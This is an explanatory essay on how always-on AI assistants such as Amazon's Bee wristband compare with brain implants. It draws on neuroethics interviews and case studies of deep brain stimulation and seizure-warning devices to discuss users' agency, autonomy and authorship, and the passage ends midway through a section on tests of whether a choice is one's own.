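# Tightly coupled AI assistants and user agency: what brain implants can teach

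## What makes an AI assistant tightly coupled to its user?

An AI assistant is a system built on a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to interpret and produce language) that advises a person, drafts for them or acts on their behalf. Most people know assistants as a chat window, which they open to ask a question and close once they have an answer. In the past few years, companies have also begun to sell assistants in wristbands, clips and glasses that stay on all day, keep a record of what they pick up, and offer help without being asked. Coupling is how continuously and closely a system senses, adapts to and influences one user, so an assistant in an always-on wristband is much more tightly coupled to its user than one in a chat window.

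Brain implants are an older case of tight coupling. Some adjust their electrical pulses to a patient's brain activity, some warn of seizures, and some turn brain signals into words. For about twenty years, patients, doctors and philosophers have asked who is choosing and acting when a person uses such an implant. They have developed terms for discussing this that also apply to AI assistants.

The following day is invented, but companies sell every function in it. A project manager wears Bee, Amazon's wristband with microphones. At breakfast her husband mentions that the car needs an inspection by the end of the month, and a reminder appears in the app on her phone. At ten she runs a meeting without taking notes, because the app will have a summary and a to-do list. She accepts the calendar entry it proposes and ignores the rest. In the afternoon a shopping assistant buys printer ink, following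 an instruction she gave in spring and has since forgotten. In the evening the app shows her, from several weeks of conversations, that she promises herself on Mondays to exercise and has given up by Friday. She is slightly annoyed and goes for a run. The run is her own act, but she would not have gone without the wristband.

### Six features to check

Coupling is a matter of degree, and a buyer can estimate it by asking six things about a product.

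- **Continuous sensing:** does it take in data while the user is busy with something else?
- **Memory:** can it use next month what it took in today?
- **Adaptation to one person:** would two people who make the same request get different results, because of what it has stored about each?
- **Unprompted initiative:** does it ever start the exchange?
- **Power to act:** can it send, book or buy something, and does it need a yes each time?
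- **Difficulty of switching off:** what must the user do to be rid of it, and what do they lose?

| Feature | Search engine | Chatbot | Wearable assistant (Bee) | Acting agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Continuous sensing | No, only queries | No, only messages and uploads | Yes, nearby speech while the microphone is on | Partly, the accounts and files it may open |
| Memory | Search history | The conversation, often earlier ones too | 14 days free, more by subscription | Task records, saved preferences |
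| Adaptation | Some, in the ranking | Moderate | High: voice, family, habits | Moderate to high |
| Initiative | Almost none | Little | Frequent suggestions | Carries out standing instructions |
| Power to act | None | Drafts, which the user sends | Small: links to email and calendar | Large: sends, books, buys |
| Switching off | Easy | Easy, at the cost of saved context | A button, but the memory stays behind | Withdraw permissions, stop tasks under way |

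The entries describe typical products, and individual ones differ. A product can rank high in one column and low in another. Bee senses a great deal but can do little, while a shopping agent may sense almost nothing and still spend the user's money. Systems tie people to them most closely when several of these features form a loop. The system records what the person does, uses that record to suggest something, and then records how the person responds. If the person goes for an evening run it suggested, for example, that run becomes part of the pattern it uses the next week.

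The other people in the room can't switch the assistant off. Irtaza Shahid, a computer scientist interviewed about smart glasses in *AI Assistants Belong in Your Ears, Not on Your Face* (Loeffler, 2026), describes a privacy asymmetry in which the wearer knows that a sensing device is running but the people nearby may not.

### What is on sale in late 2026

Amazon bought Bee, a San Francisco startup, in July 2025 and relaunched its products on 15 October 2026. *Amazon launches new "personal AI" devices that can listen to your conversations* (CBS News, 2026) describes two models: a silicone band called the Frontier ($74.99) and a card-sized recorder called the Eclipse ($99.99) that attaches to the back of a phone. Both transcribe meetings and everyday talk, then recommend goals and actions. The Frontier has no screen. According to *Amazon's new AI note-taking hardware debuts with a wearable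 option* (Rao, 2026), it has two microphones, a button that controls them and a light that shows when they are on, and the owner can set the microphones to turn off after a period of silence. Rao adds that the devices link to Gmail, Google Calendar and Outlook. Buyers get 14 days of memory free, and a subscription at $11.99 a month adds unlimited recent summaries and connections to Alexa+ (Amazon's voice assistant), Amazon's shop and other companies' apps.

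Amazon describes Bee as more than a note-taker, saying it learns how its wearer tends to respond to stress and how the wearer's idea of their time differs from how they spend it. The Star's *Amazon has big hopes for wearable AI* (2026) adds that Bee can detect a speaker's mood, as could a health tracker that Amazon discontinued in 2023. The technology site GeekWire lists one feature that connects conversations to email and calendar and another that finds patterns across weeks.

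Siegler (2026), an early owner of the Bee wristband, reports in *Bee Here Now* that the device identified family members by name and eventually picked up their wants and needs, although Siegler had registered only one voice. When a hotel charged Siegler for a drink that Siegler had not ordered, Bee's summary of the conversation with the bartender supported Siegler's recollection. Amazon says that Bee never stores the audio and that users can delete transcripts and summaries, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Launches New Bee 'Personal AI' Devices That Listen to Conversations* (2026). Siegler writes that Bee can also make recordings, which is hard to reconcile with Amazon's claim. Deleting the audio protects the bartender's privacy, but anyone who doubts the summary can then check it only against a transcript that Bee also produced.

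Meta's Muse Charm, which costs $299, reached American buyers in early December 2026. It has voice control, two cameras and its own 5G connection, and it works without a phone after setup, as News Radio 570 WWNC's *Meta Launches Muse Charm AI Device For $299* (2026) reports. Its touchscreen, about two inches across, mainly displays a mascot, according to TechSpot's *Meta's Muse Charm is a $299 pocket AI gadget* (2026). Meta markets it as the first device for Muse, a personal AI agent that takes notes, sets reminders and completes tasks, so it is closer than Bee to the last column of the table. Other products offer single features of a tightly coupled assistant. Amazon (2026) advertises that Alexa+ provides information before the user asks for it, and Amazon lists automated purchases among the uses of its shopping assistant.

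Makers are also trying glasses, pins, pendants and clip-on recorders. Reuters' *From smart glasses to AI pins* (2026) found that fear of covert recording could slow all of them. Several British venues, including the pub chain Wetherspoon, have restricted smart glasses.

### Four kinds of implant

Deep brain stimulation (DBS) treats illness with electrical pulses from electrodes that a surgeon places deep in the brain. The pulses change the activity of the tissue around the electrodes, which in Parkinson's disease can relieve tremor and stiffness. In the usual, open-loop form of DBS, the device senses nothing, and a clinician chooses the settings, largely by trial and error. The US Food and Drug Administration has approved DBS for the symptoms of motor disorders, but psychiatric use was still experimental when Brown (2019) wrote *Modulating Agency*.

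In closed-loop DBS, the device also records brain activity in real time and adjusts its own stimulation in response. Clinicians and engineers still decide what it responds to and within what limits, but no human makes the individual adjustments. In *Closed-Loop Neurotechnologies, Agency and Mental Interference*, Tesink, Douglas and colleagues (2026) expect future versions to use machine learning to choose the output, and they note that such devices generally need no mental participation from the patient. The settings can change while the patient is asleep or thinking about something else.

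A seizure-warning implant only gives the patient information. Electrodes record brain activity, an algorithm that engineers have fitted to the patient's own recordings estimates how likely a seizure is, and a device outside the body displays the result. Nothing in the brain changes unless the patient acts on the warning, for example by sitting down or taking medicine. *Embodiment and Estrangement* (Gilbert, Cook and colleagues, 2017) reports interviews with patients from the first human trial of such an implant.

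A communication brain-computer interface (BCI) senses the activity that goes with an attempt to speak, write or move, and turns it into text, speech or a command. It changes what appears on a screen or comes out of a loudspeaker. Engineers calibrate the decoder, and the user has to supply the intention each time. That is harder than it sounds: Caspar, De Beir and colleagues (2021), in *How using brain-machine interfaces influences the human sense of agency*, point out that acting through such an interface gives less control than ordinary movement, tires the user more and lacks the usual feedback from muscles and skin. (Authors draw the border of "BCI" differently. Gilbert and colleagues apply the term to the seizure-warning implant, and some writers extend it to DBS.)

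These implants differ in how much they involve the patient. Closed-loop DBS can adjust stimulation without the patient doing anything. A seizure-warning implant advises the patient, who then decides what to do. With a communication BCI, the patient starts each action and the machine completes it. AI assistants can work in each of these ways, for example by making a purchase under a standing instruction, suggesting a reminder or completing a sentence. Implants are much harder to remove, however. Richter (2026), in *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces*, observes that a patient may be able to turn an implant off but cannot easily reverse the surgery, whereas people can put other devices away, at least to some degree.

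### Agency, sense of agency, autonomy and authorship

People use these four words loosely. This rarely matters in ordinary life, because someone who has one of the things they name usually has the rest, but a person who uses a device can have some without the others.

Agency is the capacity to act on one's own intentions, while sense of agency is the feeling of being the one who acts. Tesink and colleagues give the example of a woman with Parkinson's disease whose implant increases her agency by improving her movement, but reduces her sense of agency because she feels alienated from the device. *Consent in flux*, which draws on interviews with nine users of brain-computer interfaces, describes the opposite case. When the system issued a wrong command, one user got cross with themselves for not concentrating properly. They still felt in charge even though they had not controlled the output.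 Other users feel too little control. All seven participants in *Motor imagery-based brain-computer interfaces* reported only partial or low control over what they were doing, and one credited "an algorithm or an artificial intelligence". Users' reports of feeling in or out of control are therefore poor evidence of whether they are in control.

Autonomy means governing oneself by competent decisions and by motives that are one's own. Someone brainwashed into doing harm has agency, because they act intentionally and their beliefs and desires explain each step, but they lack autonomy because their motives came from somebody else. A person can also have autonomy but lack agency. A woman with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that gradually paralyses the body, may decide for good reasons of her own what to tell her family, but be unable to say it until a BCI restores some of her capacity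 to communicate.

A person has authorship of a choice, text or action when it counts as their own work. An applicant who freely asks an assistant for a personal essay, reads it and submits it has exercised agency, and perhaps autonomy, but may rightly feel that the essay is not theirs. If an assistant with access to someone's email sends an angry letter that the user had written but decided to keep in the drafts folder, the user is still the author of the letter, even though they did not send it.

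### Four dimensions of agency for device users

Schönau, Dasgupta and colleagues argue in *Mapping the Dimensions of Agency* that neuroethics, the study of the ethics of brain science and its devices, had been dividing what users experience as one problem into separate ones. They propose four dimensions of agency.

- **Responsibility** concerns intentional control over a goal-directed action. It comes into question when a BCI misreads its user and moves a robotic arm.
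- **Privacy** concerns how far a person can negotiate other people's access to their information, their decisions and their body.
- **Authenticity** concerns whether a person can connect their past, present and future selves and act in line with the result.
- **Trust** concerns whether a person can rely on what they perceive through the device, and on themselves while using it.

A problem in one dimension can lead to a problem in another. For example, a user who doubts that they caused a movement may then ask, as Schönau and colleagues put it, "Did I really do that? Is this me?" A treatment can also shift a problem from one dimension to another, and a doctor who asks about only one kind of side effect will miss the shift.

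The dimensions also apply fairly well to a wristband. Siegler's bar bill is a small example of trust, and an easy one because the summary matched Siegler's memory. If they had disagreed, Siegler would have had to choose which to trust.

Schönau and colleagues put agency before autonomy because a person must be able to act before anyone can ask whether the act was self-governed. Richter reverses this order, arguing that behaviour counts as action only if the person can take a stance towards it, which is already a form of autonomy. Richter divides autonomy into operational, strategic and moral levels. On this account, someone deciding whether to run from a robber, pay or claim to have no wallet is still strategically autonomous. Richter holds that machines can work at the first two levels but not the moral one, so patients can delegate those two to a device without endangering their moral autonomy.

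Schönau and colleagues disagree with Richter partly over what "autonomous" means. They reserve the word for action free of undermining influences, while Richter applies it to nearly every deliberate act. The stricter use is more helpful for assistants because it allows for a worry that is easy to miss at Richter's lower levels. An assistant could gradually change what people want while leaving them perfectly able to act and plan.

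### How research on human-computer interaction uses the words

Researchers who study how people use computers have raised the same concerns more bluntly. *AI-Mediated Self* (2026) reviews 102 papers from this field, published between 2013 and July 2025, nearly 70% of them in 2024 and 2025. It sorts the risks they raise into four groups: agency and autonomy (72 papers), identity, authorship and self-perception (62), relationships and the regulation of emotion (57), and confidence, reflection and meaning (48). A paper can belong to more than one group. The review also counts the roles the papers give AI. The most common is a collaborative partner (88), followed by a bounded tool (69), an "intimate mirror" for self-exploration (54) and a representative that speaks or acts for the person (24).

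The review groups agency and autonomy together, whereas neuroethicists distinguish them. However, it separates *material* autonomy, which is real authority over a decision and the practical capacity to use it, from *perceived* autonomy, the experience of meaningful freedom. This is close to the difference between agency and the sense of agency. To show that material and perceived autonomy can differ, the review cites a study of recommender systems in which users felt that a "puppet master" had settled their apparent choices in advance. Under authorship, it describes American teenagers who used language models for college application essays. The results were less personally meaningful than essays they wrote alone, but the students thought the AI's versions were of higher quality and lost confidence in their own ability.

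The counts show what researchers in this field worry about. The figure of 72 out of 102 is not the share of AI systems that damage agency, or even the share of studies that found damage. The reviewers took the risks mostly from discussion sections, where authors write about what might go wrong. They also searched for papers with words such as "agency" and "identity", so a high count for those topics was likely from the start.

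The review also proposes a scale of *proximity*, meaning how far a person takes an AI's contributions into their understanding of themselves. It runs from separated (a grammar checker) through coordinated (a brainstorming aid) and integrated (an AI-written essay that shapes the user's account of their own life) to merged, where the person can no longer tell their own thoughts from the system's suggestions. Proximity describes the person, whereas coupling mostly describes the product. Someone can wear Bee for a year and still think of it as a dictaphone, while a seventeen-year-old can use a chatbot for a single essay and come away with a different understanding of who they are.

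## How have brain implants changed people's choices and sense of self?

### A warning light and six patients

The seizure-warning implant only gives information, so its effect on a person's choices depends on how that person interprets the warnings. Surgeons in Australia implanted it in fifteen people with drug-resistant epilepsy. Gilbert and colleagues interviewed six of them about their sense of control and of who they were. They interviewed five in person, for about an hour each, and one by email.

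Four of the six patients said the implant had given them confidence. Patient 1 felt more in control and could "push on" with what he wanted to do, though he did not think he had changed as a person. Patient 4 ignored the signals and carried on as before. Patient 3 felt she no longer had control over what she was going to do, and became depressed.

Patient 6 had always disliked her epilepsy, which had brought her depression, anguish and teasing. The device felt alien to her at first. Later she compared it to a teddy bear, because it was there every night when she went to bed, and eventually she saw it as part of herself, saying "it was me, it became me". She slept better and could bake or shower safely. She also thought she made better decisions because she worried less about what might happen. Although she felt the device was part of her, she could still tell its estimate of her seizure risk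 from her own decision about whether to run a bath. This distinguishes her from people at the merged end of the proximity scale, who cannot tell their own thoughts from a system's suggestions.

Patient 3 had had seizures since she was sixteen and had coped by pretending that the epilepsy did not exist. The implant made that impossible. She said it was "always beeping and always red", and it made her feel sick and different from other people all the time, whereas before she had felt strange only during a seizure. She had been depressed before and recognised the feeling when it came back. Gilbert and colleagues attributed her distress to the clash between the alerts and her picture of herself. The number of alerts may have mattered as much. Patient 6 could plan around her warnings, but Patient 3's light was nearly always red, so it was of little use for deciding when to take a bath.

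Gilbert and colleagues suggest that, until more is known, doctors may reasonably refuse such implants to people who already have trouble fitting their illness into their self-image. That rule would be hard to apply, because screening before surgery could well have excluded both Patient 3, who denied her epilepsy, and Patient 6, who saw hers as an enemy.

Gilbert and colleagues think both women became estranged from themselves, Patient 3 for the worse and Patient 6 largely for the better. But they are uneasy about Patient 6 too, because she said that nothing could stop her. They read this as a distorted view of her abilities, although they concede that interviews alone cannot show whether such a view is accurate.

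Postan (2020), in *Narrative Devices*, reads the same interviews differently. Postan argues that a person's identity is the story they tell about who they are. A good story is coherent, makes sense to other people, fits the person's body and life, and is bearable to live with. It can change sharply and remain coherent, and Patient 6 may simply have become more comfortable as someone with epilepsy. On this view, Patient 3 was harmed because she lost a self-image that she could live with and act from. The contradiction alone need not have harmed her, since an unwelcome diagnosis can eventually help a person make sense of years of distress. Postan also finds a change in Patient 1, who had denied any. He relied less on his relatives, which altered their part in his story.

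Postan's reading fits Patient 6 better. She could describe her earlier self and explain what had changed and why, which would be hard to do if she had lost touch with that self. The reading also allows for differences in how patients respond to a warning, such as Patient 4's decision to dismiss one. But Postan adds that the information must be reliable. Someone who rebuilds their self-image around false warnings will eventually have experiences that don't fit it.

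### Eighteen people treated for obsessive-compulsive disorder

DBS leaves the patient less room for interpretation because it can change mood and anxiety directly, which is why it is used for obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). People with OCD have intrusive thoughts that they cannot dismiss, or feel driven to repeat acts such as washing, checking or counting, usually knowing that the acts make no sense. One patient described it as "doing something against your own will". The illness has therefore damaged the person's autonomy long before any surgery. DBS may be an option for the roughly one in ten patients who get no benefit from drugs or psychotherapy.

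*Effects of Deep Brain Stimulation on the Lived Experience of Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* (de Haan, Rietveld and colleagues, 2015) draws on interviews with 18 of the 42 people receiving this treatment at a university hospital in Amsterdam. The electrodes were in the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in motivation and reward, and clinicians chose the settings. The researchers interviewed people for one to three hours, between six months and several years after surgery, starting from open questions instead of a symptom checklist. They chose participants for the variety of their experiences and later sent them a draft of the paper to correct.

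The most common change was a drop in anxiety, often within seconds or minutes once clinicians had found good settings. Mood improved too. Then people began to forget some of their rituals, and their families often noticed first. Overcoming the remaining compulsions took hard work in psychotherapy. Thirteen of the 18 participants dared to plan and do things again, 14 took more interest in the world, and 14 felt freer. One participant, who used to avoid every place that served coffee, now wiped off a spill and carried on. Another, whom the researchers call Adrian, had always said yes to his boss for fear of losing his job. After the operation he turned down an assignment and found he was not afraid.

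People also loosened up in ways that went beyond their symptoms. Some became careless, five were more easily irritated, three grew more aggressive, mainly in traffic, and a few lost old friends. Nine reported memory problems. Seven had hypomania, a milder form of mania with high spirits and abundant energy, for about two days after a change of settings. Most of them enjoyed it and wished it had lasted longer.

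Patients' feelings sometimes changed when their symptoms did not. One person said DBS had saved their life, though they still spent about as many hours on compulsions as before. Another, on certain settings, still washed their hands in boiling water but sang while doing so, and thought this was crazy. The second case is worrying because the patient was still scalding their hands but no longer felt distressed.

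In *Becoming more oneself?*, a second paper on the same 18 people, de Haan, Rietveld and colleagues (2017) examined whether patients regarded the changes as their own. Thirteen felt that they had become more themselves, four that they had not changed, and one woman that she had become less herself. Some of the thirteen said they were now a different person and others said they were not, but they agreed that OCD no longer hid who they were. The researchers suggest that patients changed how they acted and dealt with others but kept the same convictions and outlook on life.

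A patient called Janet does not fit that suggestion very well. She used to care more about keeping a friendship than about her own feelings when a friend said something unkind. Now her feelings mattered more, which looks like a change in values. She had also become less interested in other people, could not concentrate on a magazine, and felt that she had lost her creativity. She disliked much of this, yet she believed that this was who she really was and that OCD had made her adjust too much to others, so patients can evidently see a change as their own without being glad of it.

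People with implants can also feel that a change after treatment isn't part of them. The woman who felt less like herself overall had a surge of sexual desire after treatment that seemed to her to belong to someone standing next to her. After her therapist changed the settings, she felt that this part of her was her own again. She still had a shorter temper, and a therapist who had known her since she was 15 agreed that this was new.

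Most participants had asked themselves how to tell which changes were really their own. Nine compared themselves with who they had been before the illness, several relied on what relatives or friends remembered, Adrian noticed his father's habits in himself, and one woman went by whether the change felt good. None of these tests is reliable. Adrian's OCD began when he was 13, so he has no adult self from before the illness to compare with. His wife complains that he talks to strangers, misses signs that he is annoying people, and is not the man she married, but he already had OCD when they married. When clinicians tried other settings, his compulsions came back at once, so the couple could not have his old personality back without the OCD.

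Philosophers have proposed more general tests, which de Haan and colleagues also criticise. According to Harry Frankfurt, a desire is a person's own if they accept it as their own on reflection. But this does not explain how a person should decide which desires to accept, and stimulation may affect the reflection as well as the desire. The researchers also raise a practical objection to the theory of narrative identity that Postan builds on. If patients can work almost any change into their story, doctors may ask a patient to adapt when they should be adjusting the stimulator. This objection is weaker against Postan's own use of the theory, because a seizure warning has no electrical effect on mood that a doctor could turn down.

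### A patient who had to choose between two states

In the hardest cases, stimulation impairs the judgment a patient needs to evaluate the treatment. *Manipulation of mental competence* (Leentjens and colleagues, 2004) reports on a 62-year-old Dutch man with advanced Parkinson's disease who had electrodes in the subthalamic nucleus, a small brain area that helps control movement. Three years after the operation, he was in a manic state caused by the stimulation. He behaved chaotically, had delusions of grandeur and ran up serious debts, and a mood-stabilising drug did not help. When doctors adjusted the stimulation, his insight and judgment returned, but his Parkinson's symptoms became so bad that he could not leave his bed. No setting in between controlled both the mania and the Parkinson's symptoms. Leentjens (2017) explained that the margin between too little stimulation and too much had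 shrunk as the disease progressed.

The man could live in a nursing home without stimulation, clear-headed but bedridden, or in a psychiatric ward with it, manic but able to move and take care of himself. When the stimulation was off, his doctors judged him competent to decide, and he chose to be stimulated. He entered a long-stay psychiatric ward under a legal committal.

There is good reason to give weight to what the Dutch patient said without stimulation, because he had lived in both states and could compare them, whereas in the manic state he lacked the insight to see what was wrong. The philosopher Walter Glannon, whose view Richter discusses, finds it paradoxical that the patient autonomously decides to give up his capacity to make later autonomous decisions. But people do make such decisions competently, for example when they accept heavy sedation at the end of life. The Dutch patient's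 case is stranger because he would still want things and act on those wants after losing his competence. He had agreed to the mania and to the ward, but that doesn't mean he had agreed in advance to every purchase he might try to make there.

Another philosopher, Kraemer, suggests that the patient may have chosen stimulation because he felt authentic with it and alienated without it. Richter calls this speculative, since it is not based on anything the patient said. Even a clear statement from him would be weak evidence if he had made it while manic, because the mania would have affected his judgment.

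The choice he made while competent should therefore come first, but it should not bind him permanently. Once he is manic, his doctors have grounds to discount his wishes, whether he wants to stop or continue the stimulation, so he has no effective way to change his mind. They could reduce the stimulation from time to time and ask him again, although he would be bedridden meanwhile. Richter thinks a statement written before treatment could help if a patient develops mania that doctors cannot treat. But if stimulation changes only the patient's personality, Richter holds that removing the device would intrude too far on the patient's autonomy, even if the patient had asked for removal beforehand.

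### Lost impulse control and patients who notice nothing

Other patients have lost control of particular impulses without becoming manic. *Autonomy in Depressive Patients Undergoing DBS-Treatment* describes a 64-year-old man who, on the second day after surgery, attacked hospital staff and family members and tried to steal electric wires and bath towels. His doctors found that the aggression varied with the strength of the stimulation, and they controlled it with a moderate dose of an antipsychotic. The article also mentions pathological gambling among Parkinson's patients receiving DBS.

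Frankfurt's standard example of someone who lacks autonomy is the unwilling addict, who takes a drug because of a craving he wishes he did not have. A patient who gambles and hates it is in much the same position, but can at least ask for help. It is harder to help a patient who sees nothing wrong with the gambling, and some people with DBS do not notice that they have changed. *Hypomania as an adverse effect of subthalamic nucleus stimulation* (2006) describes two such patients with Parkinson's disease. Both moved far better after surgery and complained of no side effects, but their families reported harmful hypomanic behaviour, which stopped when doctors readjusted the stimulation.

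De Haan and colleagues review studies that found the same gap between patients and relatives in larger groups. Pham and colleagues tested 40 people with Parkinson's disease before surgery and three months after. The patients had become more impulsive. Their relatives also said the patients thought less about consequences, but the patients' own ratings of this had not changed. Lewis and colleagues interviewed 27 patients and their caregivers. Six patients thought they had changed, while ten caregivers thought the patient had. A doctor who asks only the patient will miss the cases where stimulation has dulled the patient's self-awareness, though relatives are not neutral, since they have to live with the effects of the treatment.

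### How often does this happen, and is stimulation the cause?

Much of the worry about DBS goes back to interviews by Schüpbach and colleagues with 29 people who had it for Parkinson's disease. Nineteen of them felt strange or unfamiliar to themselves after surgery. One said "I feel like a robot", and another spoke of feeling like an electric doll. The philosopher Françoise Baylis argues that agency is threatened when a person's actions result from direct manipulation of the brain rather than from their own intentions or beliefs. Baylis does not think DBS endangers identity in general, because identities change throughout life and with illness. For Baylis, the danger arises when someone can no longer contribute meaningfully to authoring their own life, and pathological gambling after DBS is such a case. Richter may be right that only someone who still has an autonomous self can feel cut off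 from their actions, but that feeling does not restore control.

Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen argue that claims of personality change go beyond the evidence. Gilbert and colleagues had similarly warned, in the paper on the seizure implant, that no study should claim to predict such changes from the implant alone. Other researchers go further and say that DBS often restores patients' autonomy. In *Phenomenological Changes Associated with Deep Brain Stimulation for Obsessive Compulsive Disorder*, both patients and carers reported that people with OCD felt more themselves after treatment and were better able to act on their own desires. The paper rejects the term "personality changes" as misleading and says that DBS allows the self to develop. This is partly a matter of definition. Adrian's wife would not have used the word "develop", because it assumes that the change is a good one.

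Whether a change counts as damage also depends on what the patient wanted from the operation. The Parkinson's patients in Schüpbach's study and the patients in Amsterdam described quite similar changes. They had become more direct, more irritable and less patient. For someone whose anxiety had kept them quiet for twenty years, much of this was recovery, but the Parkinson's patients had mainly wanted to move better and had not asked for these changes.

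None of these studies can show how often DBS changes people. The samples are small, and the Amsterdam researchers chose a varied group rather than a representative one. Eleven of their 18 participants met the clinic's standard for improvement, compared with 20 of all 42 patients. Some of the most severely ill patients did not take part, nor did some who had almost completely recovered and wanted to get on with their lives. The study had no control group, participants received psychotherapy alongside DBS, and seven were still taking medication. Hope and close attention from specialists may also have helped. De Haan and colleagues cite a trial in severe depression in which 3 of 15 patients improved with real stimulation and 2 of 14 with sham stimulation, although a later trial found a difference between the two.

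Parkinson's disease itself can also cause depression, anxiety, apathy, hallucinations and delusions, and it can impair the ability to plan and control one's behaviour. *Pragmatism and the Importance of Interdisciplinary Teams in Investigating Personality Changes* stresses this point in reply to Gilbert and colleagues. Some of the patients and relatives in *Parkinson's Disease and Deep Brain Stimulation Have an Impact on My Life* described traits that had appeared during the illness and became stronger after surgery, while other changes faded within months. Without a record from before the operation, it is hard to say how much of a change is due to the stimulation. Retrospective studies disagree even on whether there was a change. *Deep Brain Stimulation* (2016), a review of the tests used in this research, describes one study in which personality traits improved in 35% of patients and worsened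 in another 35%, and a second by the same researchers that found no change.

The individual cases provide better evidence about cause. When doctors changed the stimulation settings, the Dutch patient's mania, the two Parkinson's patients' hypomania and the Amsterdam woman's unwanted desire went away. The underlying illnesses remained, so stimulation must have been at least part of the cause. Cases like these show that DBS can alter a person's judgment and wishes, but they can't be used to estimate how many people this happens to, because doctors publish the cases that strike them as unusual.

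A reliable count would also need better questions. Lewis and colleagues first asked whether DBS had changed the patient's personality, and apparently went into detail only with people who said yes. Peter, one of the Amsterdam patients, would have said no. He told de Haan and colleagues that he had not changed, but also that he still had to get used to himself. His compulsions had once filled his days and even his dreams, and after treatment he had time for his family and the news.

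## Whose action is it when a device adjusts itself?

For the patients in Amsterdam, a clinician chose the settings and could change them when a family complained. A closed-loop device may adjust itself hundreds of times a day without the patient noticing. She might then invite a friend to dinner, or stay oddly calm at a funeral. How much of that she did herself depends partly on how the loop works.

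### One loop, step by step

*Closed-loop neuromodulation in an individual with treatment-resistant depression* (Scangos, Khambhati and colleagues, 2021) describes a 36-year-old woman who had been severely depressed since childhood. Neither electroconvulsive therapy nor several combinations of antidepressants had helped her. *A brain implant that zaps away negative thoughts raises thorny ethical questions* (Karlis, 2021) calls her Sarah, the only name she wanted in print.

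The researchers first needed a brain signal that went with Sarah's worst moods. Surgeons placed ten temporary electrodes in her brain, and for ten days the team recorded from them while she repeatedly rated her depression and anxiety. To make her mood vary, the researchers had her recall events from her life, watch films and use social media. They used machine learning to find activity that separated her worse periods from her better ones. They could tell the two apart about 77% of the time using only gamma (fast electrical activity) in the amygdala, a region involved in emotion.

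During the same ten days, the team stimulated different places in her brain and asked her how she felt. Stimulating the right ventral capsule and ventral striatum, part of the brain's reward pathway, relieved her symptoms in 11 of 13 trials. The surgeons removed the temporary electrodes and, in a second operation, implanted a permanent device approved for epilepsy, with one lead in the amygdala and the other in the reward area.

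For two and a half months the device only recorded, while the researchers tuned its detector. On day 74 they switched on the stimulation, and the loop then ran like this:

1. The device measures gamma activity in the amygdala over a sliding window of two seconds.
2. If the activity crosses a threshold that the researchers fixed, the device sends a six-second burst of weak current to the reward area.
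3. The burst should bring the gamma activity down, and the device goes back to measuring.
4. After 300 bursts, which add up to half an hour of stimulation, the device stops until seven the next morning.

Sarah doesn't feel the bursts. The researchers chose a strength and length she wouldn't notice, because noticeable bursts might have interfered with her normal activities. They limited the device to 300 bursts a day because stimulation in the evening disturbed her sleep. The detector found its signal 468 times a day on average, so the device reached its limit on 81% of days, typically around 7:40 p.m.

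Her own ratings had improved by the morning after stimulation began. Her score on the main depression scale fell from 33 to 14 in twelve days, and several months later it was below 10, which counts as remission. She credits the device with "allowing me to return to my best self" in *Positive Preliminary Results in Highly Personalized Deep-Brain Stimulation Therapy for Treatment-Resistant Depression*, an article by BBRF, a foundation that had funded two of the researchers.

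Scangos and colleagues studied one patient and did not set out to show that the method works in general. Their comparison of the weeks before and after uses only two or three ratings from the week before, and the clinicians sometimes knew which stimulation she was getting. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre pointed out that nobody had compared the loop with constant stimulation, which might have worked just as well. Trials of ordinary DBS for depression have had mixed results, and *Emerging Neural Recording and Neurostimulation Technologies Based on Brain–Computer Interface* describes two large ones that ended early because stimulation did no better than the control condition. Researchers are still looking for better triggers. *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* reports on 26 patients in whom a slower rhythm, in a different part of the brain, accompanied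 depressive symptoms and also followed passing anxiety.

Sarah played a large part in setting up the loop. She consented to it, her ratings determined what the detector would treat as a bad state, and she told the team which kind of stimulation felt pleasant and energising. At home she kept filling in surveys two or three times a day. But she has no part in any single burst, and she can't tell when one is coming or that one has happened. The device can't revise its own rule, so it works rather like a thermostat that she helped to set.

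### Grief that looks like depression

Lavazza (2018), in *Freedom of Thought and Mental Integrity*, imagines a woman with such a device at the funeral of a dear friend. The device detects what looks like worsening depression and counteracts it. She notices that she isn't really sad and that she has said something out of place, and the other mourners find her cold. The example extends a real case that Klein and colleagues had reported. Frederic Gilbert, who led the interviews with the epilepsy patients, raised the same worry about Sarah's device when Karlis asked him for a comment.

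A device could also mistake ordinary happiness for a symptom. *Researcher Perspectives on Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Trials* (Muñoz, Kostick and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews with 23 researchers, nearly all of them working on closed-loop devices. One described a patient who has a wonderful weekend at a family wedding. The device takes the happiness for hypomania, and the patient is depressed again before the weekend is over.

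Both cases are hypothetical, and nobody has reported that Sarah lost her capacity to grieve. But the way the team calibrated her device makes the funeral case plausible. They used memories and films to bring out changes in her mood, so the detector may respond to some ordinary sadness as well as to her illness. Andrew Krystal, who co-wrote the study, told reporters that the aim was to eliminate her depression, not to make her happy. He thinks the device catches negative feelings set off by something in the environment before they grow into depression. A funeral could set off such a feeling, and gamma activity alone can't show whether a friend has died.

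Laura Specker Sullivan, a philosopher who works with DBS researchers, is less worried. She told Karlis that DBS for severe depression mostly resembles an antidepressant, in that it lifts lethargy and low mood without giving patients particular thoughts. She allows that the speed of the change may make it feel different. The comparison is fair for Sarah's treatment as a whole, but it fits the funeral less well, because a pill does not respond to the moment when someone begins to feel sad.

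### Four tests of whether a choice is one's own

The woman's calm at the funeral is not her own by any of the usual tests. She did not control it and does not approve of it, an electrical device produced it, and it cut her off from the people around her. It is harder to say whether Sarah's mood and actions are her own on an ordinary day when she feels well and invites a friend to dinner.

By one test, a choice is a person's own if she controls it while she is making it, which includes being able to deal with whatever is influencing her. Cassinadri (2025), in *The Right to Mental Integrity*, describes this as the ability to detect an outside influence, filter it, engage with it and counteract it. People can do that with an advertisement, but Sarah can't do it with a burst she doesn't feel. The burst's direct route to the brain need not matter, because an influence is troubling when it bypasses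 the person's reasoning, however it reaches her. Cassinadri discusses a thought experiment in which a link between two brains delivers information that the receiver can still examine and question, as if she had heard it.

Much ordinary behaviour would fail this test. People don't supervise their own amygdala, for example, and if owning a choice required awareness of everything that led to it, no one would own any of their choices. Richter points out that people do many things automatically, with little mental effort. Glannon, whom Tesink and colleagues quote, sees no fundamental difference between sharing control with a device and sharing it with the unconscious processes of a normal brain.

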